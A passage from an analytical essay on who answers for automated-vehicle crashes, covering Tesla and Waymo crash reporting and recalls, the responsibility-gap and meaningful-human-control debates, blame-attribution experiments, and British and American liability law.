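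Crash data can also help a company defend itself. When a Tesla Model 3 drove into a house in Texas and killed a 76-year-old woman, the NTSB found that the driver had pressed the accelerator all the way down and overridden the driver assistance, according to Law360's *Tesla Driver 'Overrode' Autopilot In Fatal Crash, NTSB Says*. A company with a good case therefore has its own reason to preserve the data. Tesla's lawyer told the Miami jury that the snapshot was "an amazingly helpful piece of information".

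### Crash reports with the story removed

Courts examine very few crashes. For the rest, the main public source is the crash reports that companies file under NHTSA's standing order, which covers both automated driving systems and Level 2 driver assistance. The order lets companies claim confidentiality for three things an outsider would need to trace a crash to the choice behind it: the software version, whether the car was within its operating limits, and the written account of what happened.

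In June 2026, Senators Edward Markey and Richard Blumenthal wrote to NHTSA about Tesla's crash reports and safety statistics (Office of Senator Markey, 2026). They stated that Tesla is the only company that regularly redacts details of these crashes as confidential business information. They also asked why the agency lets Tesla redact "all details", which overstates the problem, since the public data still includes details such as where a crash happened and how badly people were hurt. But if readers know that a Tesla hit a cyclist in Phoenix and can't find out whether the car was turning, overtaking or running a red light, they have little chance of connecting the crash to a design choice.

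The senators' other complaint, which relies heavily on a Reuters investigation, is about Tesla's claims that Full Self-Driving (Supervised) is far safer than human driving. Tesla compared crashes in which its own cars' airbags inflated with federal figures for crashes in which a vehicle had to be towed, a broader category. Suppose human drivers have 20 crashes that require a tow over a certain distance, and airbags inflate in 8 of them. A fleet that drove just as well would also have 8 airbag crashes over that distance, but comparing those 8 with the 20 tow crashes would make it appear to have 60 per cent fewer crashes. The federal data includes a count of airbag crashes that Tesla could have used instead.

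Tesla also compared its cars with the average vehicle on American roads, which is much older and lacks many modern safety features. Some of the apparent advantage would therefore come from the car rather than the driving system. A fairer comparison would use the same Tesla models on similar roads with the system switched off.

Crash counts also depend on how recently the system must have been on for a crash to be included. Tesla's figures include a crash if Full Self-Driving was on within the last five seconds, while NHTSA's order uses 30 seconds. Suppose the car drifts towards a barrier, the driver takes over and struggles to regain control, and the car crashes eight seconds later. NHTSA's order would cover the crash, but Tesla's statistics would leave it out. A 30-second window also includes some crashes that had nothing to do with the system, so it suits a regulator looking for possible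 defects better than a company measuring its safety record. Tesla could publish figures for both windows so that readers can see how much the choice changes the results.

Some crashes may be missing from Tesla's figures. Tesla acknowledges in its safety report that it can fail to record an event if the mobile connection is poor or the car's communication equipment is damaged. The most violent crashes are the most likely to destroy that equipment, so the missing crashes may be worse than the recorded ones.

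This makes Tesla's published comparison weak evidence that Full Self-Driving is safer than a human driver, though it does not show that the system is more dangerous. NHTSA cannot easily check Tesla's claim, because its order does not require companies to report how many miles their cars drive. The agency describes the order as an early warning of defects, not a way to compare companies. The senators asked NHTSA to collect data on mileage, near misses, traffic violations and blocked emergency vehicles.

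### A blank box on the recall form

The form that companies file with NHTSA when they recall a vehicle in the United States has a box headed "Description of the cause". Waymo left it empty in its recall reports on school buses and on freeway construction zones. The school bus report instead explains the cause in some detail under the description of the defect, including the date of the release that introduced it. Someone who searched only the cause boxes of many recalls would miss one of the clearest public explanations of how engineers' choices combined to produce a fault.

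The construction-zone report is less informative. Waymo gives two possible causes, wrong priorities and poor recognition, and joins them with "and/or". According to the form's chronology, Waymo restricted freeway driving in May until it could identify and address the "root causes". It returned to freeways in June, so it presumably thought it knew the causes by then, but the report it filed in July still doesn't specify which cause applied to which car. "And/or" may be accurate if different cars failed for different reasons. Stating the cause for each of the 13 entries would have settled this, and would probably have revealed little of value to a rival.

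NHTSA could fix part of the problem by rejecting forms with an empty cause box. A company that did not know the cause could say so on the form, which would also help people judge whether the remedy was likely to work.

### Secrecy and technical difficulty

Companies have real reasons to keep some records private. Video from a crash can show injured people and passers-by. Detailed logs could help a competitor copy a design, and a frank account of an error may become evidence in a lawsuit. In 2025, Tesla opposed a Washington Post lawsuit seeking crash data from NHTSA. Tesla argued that rivals could use the data to judge how well each version of its hardware and software worked. The companies that would not tell Senator Markey how often remote staff help their cars called the numbers confidential or potentially misleading.

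These reasons justify withholding some records more than others. Source code and raw sensor data can reveal how a product works, but a paragraph explaining that a car turned left across a cyclist's path reveals very little. If the senators are right that other companies routinely publish such paragraphs, Tesla's competitors evidently think that doing so won't seriously harm them. Tesla's argument for withholding software versions is commercially stronger, but it also supports publishing them, because buyers and other road users have good reason to want to know which version crashes more.

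One way to separate concealment from technical difficulty is to check whether full access to the company's records would answer an investigator's question. In the Cruise case it would have, because the video showed the dragging. It would also show how often Waymo's cars request help. But even with full access, an investigator may not be able to tell which of millions of recordings taught an end-to-end model to pass too close to a cyclist.

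Sometimes an outcome can't be traced to a choice because nobody kept the record. Gaps in data and labelling kept Tesla from identifying every crash that happened with its system in use. Those gaps may reflect an honest technical limit, but people at Tesla had decided what the cars would record and how staff would label it. Greentheonly told Thadani and Siddiqui that Tesla has since tightened access to the data in its cars, and that he could not recover a snapshot from a similar crash today. Tighter security protects owners from thieves and hackers, but crash victims will depend on Tesla to find its own copy of the data unless the company also gives them a reliable way to obtain it.

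## Who is answerable for choices made long before a crash?

Even complete records would not settle who should answer for a crash, because causing harm, deserving blame for it and having to pay for it are different things. An engineer may have caused a crash, in that choosing a different threshold would have prevented it, yet deserve no blame because nobody could have foreseen the situation. The company may still have to compensate the victim. A manager who ignores a warning about faulty software deserves blame even if nobody gets hurt.

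Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018), in *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, point out that some kinds of legal liability require only a fairly simple causal link, while criminal responsibility usually requires knowledge, intention, capacity and opportunity. A company can therefore have to pay damages for a crash even if no one is criminally responsible for it.

### Measuring who caused what

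Engineers can use a replay to test whether a choice changed an outcome. George, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2025), in *Feasible Action Space Reduction for Quantifying Causal Responsibility in Continuous Spatial Interactions*, measure something else, which is how far one road user narrows another's options. They take all the ways a person could speed up, slow down or turn over a short period, and work out how many would avoid a collision. They then compare what the other road user did with the move that people would normally expect:

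FeAR = (V_expected − V_actual)/V_expected

V_expected is the size that the person's set of safe options would have been if the other road user had made the expected move, and V_actual is its size given what the other road user did. Scores run from −1 to 1. In one example, a robot cuts across a pedestrian's path and removes 30 per cent of the pedestrian's safe options, so it scores 0.3. The pedestrian slows down, which gives the robot 10 per cent more safe options, so the pedestrian scores −0.1. A score of 1 would mean that the pedestrian could not avoid a collision.

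Surprisingly, a road user in one simulated crossing scored 0.1 for slowing down, because it stayed in the other's way longer, and −0.2 for speeding up, because it cleared the path sooner. The measure also misses the case where two vehicles close in on a stationary person from opposite sides. Each vehicle scores 0, because the person would still have no escape if only one of them had behaved as expected.

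In its present form, the measure can't be applied to people who are not on the road, such as engineers, because it relies on each person's position and speed. It also ignores everything that happened before the calculation's starting moment. Nor does it include what anyone knew or intended, which George and colleagues accept is necessary for judging blame.

Investigators could extend a count of the safe options a car takes from a pedestrian by replaying the scene with one setting changed. In an invented example, a pedestrian would have 100 safe options if the car made the expected move but has only 70 after the move it makes. When engineers replay the scene with a longer crosswalk margin, the pedestrian has 95, so the short margin accounts for 25 of the 30 lost options. The replay would link a number in a settings file to its effect on a particular pedestrian, but it would not show who chose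 the number or whether the choice was reasonable.

The result would depend heavily on the expected move, because a road user who makes that move scores 0 by definition. George and colleagues suggest the default action programmed into an automated system as one candidate. That would be a bad choice for this purpose, because a car would score 0 whenever it followed its default programming, and the calculation would leave out its designers' influence. It would be better to base the expected move on traffic law or a model of a careful driver.

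### The responsibility gap

Some philosophers argue that for certain machines there is nobody to blame. Matthias (2004), in *The responsibility gap*, makes an argument that runs roughly as follows:

1. People are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which requires knowing the relevant facts and being able to choose between alternatives.
2. A machine that learns can change the rules it acts on, so its makers and operators cannot predict what it will do in a given situation.
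3. People who cannot predict what a machine will do don't have enough control over it.
4. Therefore nobody is responsible for some of the things that learning machines do.

Matthias gives the example of a lift that learns from the traffic in an office tower. It leaves an executive waiting on the 34th floor for half an hour, and the executive misses a meeting at great cost. With an ordinary lift, the operator answers for normal use and the manufacturer for defects. But this lift had adjusted its own settings as it was meant to, so the manufacturer can reply that it could have neither predicted nor prevented the delay.

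In 2007, the philosopher Robert Sparrow made a similar argument about autonomous weapons. If such a weapon commits a war crime, he argued, its programmers did not choose the target, its commander could not control the choice, and punishing a machine makes no sense. Sparrow concluded that using these weapons would be wrong, whereas Matthias thinks society is unlikely to give up learning machines.

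The second premise applies less well to cars than to lifts. The machines Matthias describes keep learning after delivery, while developers usually train a driving network before release and can test each version. They still can't test every situation, so some of the network's behaviour remains unpredictable.

The third premise is the weakest. Someone who can't predict a particular event may still control the risk of it. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven compare this with deciding an important matter by tossing a coin. You can't predict the result, but you chose to rely on the coin, so you can't blame it. Similarly, a drunk driver may be unable to control the car at the moment of the crash, but is responsible for choosing to drink before driving. A company that sends a trained network onto public roads knows the network will sometimes do things nobody predicted. The company also chooses the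 roads, the independent checks and whether to put a safety driver in the car.

Matthias partly anticipates this reply. He concedes in a footnote that the manufacturer might be responsible for selling the lift without properly advertising its dangers, but he treats this as a separate point and suggests there may have been no safer kind to sell. But people want a robotaxi company to answer specifically for its decision to deploy the car, and there are safer alternatives, such as keeping to slower streets or using a human driver.

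A smaller gap in responsibility remains even when a company tests its cars thoroughly and keeps them to suitable roads. If a freak combination of events still kills someone, perhaps nobody deserves blame. Matthias accepts this for ordinary accidents, such as when a technician on Earth loses a remotely controlled Mars rover in a sandstorm and society bears the loss. The victim's family would need compensation but not someone to blame. It is more worrying when several people each know part of what is wrong and none of them thinks it is their job to act.

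### Two conditions for control

Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven try to prevent that situation with an account of meaningful human control, an idea from the debate about autonomous weapons. They set two necessary conditions for such control, tracking and tracing.

Tracking requires a system to respond to the human moral reasons that matter in the circumstances, and to the relevant facts. Getting the right answer by luck is not enough. For example, an image classifier told wolves from huskies by the snow in the background, so it would have called a husky in the snow a wolf.

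Tracing requires at least one person involved in designing or using the system to understand what it can do and what effects it might have. The same person must understand that others may legitimately hold them to account for it. If a weapon's programmers know its limits but leave responsibility to the commanders, and the commanders accept responsibility but overestimate the weapon, nobody meets both requirements.

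Some of Tesla's annotators described an instruction to ignore "No Turn on Red" signs. Nobody outside Tesla has shown that it affected customers' cars, but suppose it did. A city might put up such a sign because drivers turning there cannot see people crossing. A car that had never learned the sign would turn on red whether or not the sign was there, so it would not be tracking the city's reason. But it would be responding well to the wishes of anyone at Tesla who wanted it to drive like a human.

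Whether the car meets the tracking condition therefore depends on whose reasons count. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven accept that a system can be under human control and still serve bad ends, as when a commander knowingly uses a weapon unlawfully. But they say a car's system should always comply with the traffic rules set by public authorities, and only sometimes with unwritten conventions, so the instruction fails by their standard.

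Suryana and colleagues simulated a car behind a cyclist to measure tracking. When the score for the car's current path fell below 0.7, the software generated new paths and scored them. This makes a failure of tracking easier to notice, but someone still has to choose the threshold and decide whose reasons to include.

Tracing is harder to assess because knowledge of the instruction may have been split between several people. The annotators knew which signs they were ignoring, but probably not how engineers would use the labels. The engineers understood the training but may not have known about the instruction. The driver was legally responsible for the turn but could not have known about any of this. Whoever gave the instruction is the most likely to meet the tracing condition. If that person understood that cars might make illegal turns and accepted having to answer for them, the condition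 was met, even though the instruction was bad.

A company could make it much clearer who is answerable for its labelling guidelines by having a named person approve each one, along with a short description of its expected effect on the road. That person would need the authority to reject a guideline, because otherwise they could be blamed for one they had no power to stop.

### The nearest human

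A car's crumple zone absorbs the impact of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish (2019), in *Moral Crumple Zones*, uses this as a metaphor for how blame can fall on a person who works with an automated system. According to a summary by EPIC, an organisation for ethnographers, the nearest human operator may bear most of the moral and legal responsibility when the system fails. Blaming the operator protects the technology's reputation, whether or not anyone intended it.

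In March 2019, a county prosecutor found no basis for holding Uber criminally liable for its fatal crash in Tempe. Prosecutors later charged the test operator, Rafaela Vasquez, with negligent homicide, which carried a minimum sentence of one year in prison, according to KTNV's *Backup driver in self-driving Uber that killed woman pleads guilty*. In July 2023, she pleaded guilty to the lesser crime of endangerment, and a judge sentenced her to three years of supervised probation, as NHPR's *Backup driver of an autonomous Uber pleads guilty to endangerment* (2023) reports. Her conviction could become a misdemeanour if she completed probation. Uber had agreed to compensate some of the victim's relatives in a settlement reached within two weeks of the crash.

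But Vasquez also bore some blame. The NTSB had named her failure to watch the road as the probable cause. She was able to intervene, at least until the last few seconds, and had good reason to know that this was her job.

The metaphor fits Uber's position better than it fits hers. Uber had designed emergency rules that depended on its operators while weakening its own checks on them. It could also have foreseen that people find it hard to keep watching a machine that usually works. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven argue that designers should find out whether drivers are able and motivated to do their part, instead of just assigning it to them. Uber had not checked this well enough for its own operators.

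Prosecutors can more easily prove what one operator was doing on her phone than that any one manager had the state of mind a crime requires. The managers who cut the number of operators and the engineers who wrote the braking rules could each have thought the other safeguard was enough. That helps explain why prosecutors might charge only the operator, but the result is still unfair, because although she deserved some of the blame, the people who had made her the main safeguard deserved a good deal of it too.

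A driverless taxi has no operator in the front seat, so the person most directly involved in an incident may be a remote assistant. The assistant who gave a Waymo the wrong answer about a school bus in Austin would be easy to blame, even though other people designed the process.

### How people divide the blame

Experiments suggest that people blame a human more than a machine for a crash only under certain conditions. *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018) reports three studies, each with between 382 and 786 people in its main analysis. Participants read about a car that killed a pedestrian, then rated how much the human driver, the car and its maker were each to blame for the death and how much each had caused it. In the shared-control cases, either a human drove with a machine as backup or a machine drove with a human as backup.

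When only the human or only the machine made a mistake, people blamed the one that had erred. The average rating was 53.4 for a human who had erred and 49.8 for a machine, a difference that was not statistically significant. When both failed to prevent the death, people rated the human about 17 points higher than the machine in the first study and 13 points higher in the second. In the second study, the car and its maker averaged 75.6 when no human was driving, 59.5 when a human was the backup and 48.5 when the machine was the backup. Participants considered humans and machines equally competent, so a low opinion of the machine doesn't explain the difference. The difference disappeared in the third study, where the car had to hit either one person or five.

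Awad and colleagues conclude that juries may be too lenient towards the makers of cars with shared control, and that federal rules might work better than lawsuits. The first conclusion is plausible for driver assistance, where typically the system missed something and the driver wasn't watching. But the study's participants read short descriptions, whereas jurors hear days of evidence about a company's decisions. The Miami jury in the Key Largo case assigned the driver twice as much fault as Tesla, but imposed punitive damages on Tesla alone.

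Meier, Wylie and Laham (2025), in *Who's to Blame?*, found no such leniency toward machines in three studies with 628 people. Their scenarios covered driving, medicine and military decisions, and participants blamed whoever had broken a norm, whether human or machine. One likely reason for the difference is that the humans and machines in these scenarios acted independently. If so, people may blame a machine less because a human was supposed to be supervising it.

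People hold manufacturers and the government more responsible for a crash caused by an autonomous vehicle than for one caused by a human driver, according to research cited in *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026). In *It's the AI's fault, not mine*, which was not about cars, participants on average assigned 40 per cent of the responsibility to the programmer, 35 to the company, 17 to the government and 8 to the AI. The programmer's larger share is odd, because the company usually decides the budget and the release date. People may find it easier to blame an individual than an organisation.

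Blaming the AI itself is a practical problem because an AI can't pay anyone. In *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (Nguyen, Xu and colleagues, 2026), 199 Americans acted as jurors in cases about harm from generative AI, such as a voice-cloning scam. Each judged two cases, dividing the fault among the victim, the user, the company that deployed the AI and the AI itself. About 36 per cent gave the AI some of the fault. The researchers then told them that an AI is not a legal person and asked them to divide the fault again.

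Some of the AI's share of the blame moved to the victim or the user instead of the company in 27 to 73 per cent of the cases where someone had blamed the AI, depending on how the researchers counted. For example, a juror might assign 30 per cent of the blame to the AI, 40 to the company, 20 to the user and 10 to the victim. If 10 of the AI's 30 points move to the victim, a victim who lost $100,000 can recover $80,000 instead of $90,000. Something similar could happen to a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, though jurors may be less willing to blame a pedestrian than someone who fell for a scam.

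Few of these experiments describe an upstream choice in any detail. *Understanding Attitudes toward Autonomous Vehicle in Tort Liability* (Cho et al., 2026) comes closer. In its experiment, 4,200 South Koreans judged night-time crashes in legal terms, and another 2,000, added in March 2026, judged them in everyday language. The researchers varied whether the automated car had safety technology that could prevent the crashes, such as a new infrared camera. Comparing those cases should show whether people hold a car's owner or maker accountable for a sensor that someone decided to leave out.

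### Who pays in Britain and the United States

British law lets victims claim compensation without first proving that a label, a threshold or a line of code was defective, or who was responsible for it. Under the Automated and Electric Vehicles Act 2018, if an insured automated car causes an accident while driving itself, its insurer must compensate the victim. The insurer can then try to recover the money from whoever was legally responsible, such as the manufacturer. A victim's own carelessness can reduce the payment. A policy can also limit what an insured person recovers if they altered the software against the policy's terms, or failed to install an update they should have known was critical to safety.

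The Automated Vehicles Act 2024 requires a company to take responsibility for each authorised car's driving. The person in the driving seat generally can't be prosecuted for how the car drives itself, but must take over when the car properly signals them to. The Act also makes it a crime for the company to give false safety information or withhold it, with heavier penalties if someone dies or is seriously injured as a result. This offence comes closer to punishing choices made before a crash than anything in the Uber case, although it covers dishonesty about a design rather than carelessness in designing it.

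A weakness of the British system is that a court may never examine the choice behind a crash. Once the insurer has paid the victim, it may decide that suing the manufacturer would cost more than it could recover. Insurers might still raise premiums for cars that crash often, which would put some pressure on their makers.

The United States has no equivalent national scheme. State law mostly decides who pays, and a victim who sues a manufacturer generally has to prove that it was careless or that its product was defective, often by showing that a safer design was available. Proving this can require expensive experts and records that only the company holds, as the missing Tesla snapshot showed. A successful lawsuit can expose earlier choices that a British insurer might never investigate, but the victim can wait a long time for money to cover medical care.

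How much a victim recovers also depends on how the state divides fault. In an example from Nguyen and colleagues, a victim who is 1 per cent at fault for a $100,000 loss recovers $99,000 under comparative negligence but nothing under contributory negligence. In a state with the contributory rule, a pedestrian who crossed illegally could recover nothing, however badly engineers had written the car's prediction rules. Many states use a compromise, in which victims recover nothing only if their share of the fault reaches about half.

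States also differ on how much each defendant must pay. Under proportionate liability, each pays only for its own share of the fault, which is why the Miami verdict made Tesla, found 33 per cent at fault, liable for about $43 million of the $129 million in losses. Under joint and several liability, the victims could have collected the full $129 million from Tesla. Some states apply that rule only to a defendant with more than half of the fault, and there Tesla would have owed only its share.

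Nguyen and colleagues suggest joint and several liability for those who deploy or use generative AI without reasonable care. A similar rule for cars would help victims when jurors put most of the blame on a driver who cannot pay, but not when jurors shift blame to the victim, because courts first subtract the victim's share from the damages.

The two countries differ less over driver assistance. The British insurance scheme for automated cars does not cover it, and in both countries the person behind the wheel remains the driver and is usually the first to face a claim. A driver who wants the manufacturer to share the cost has to show what was wrong with software they usually cannot inspect.
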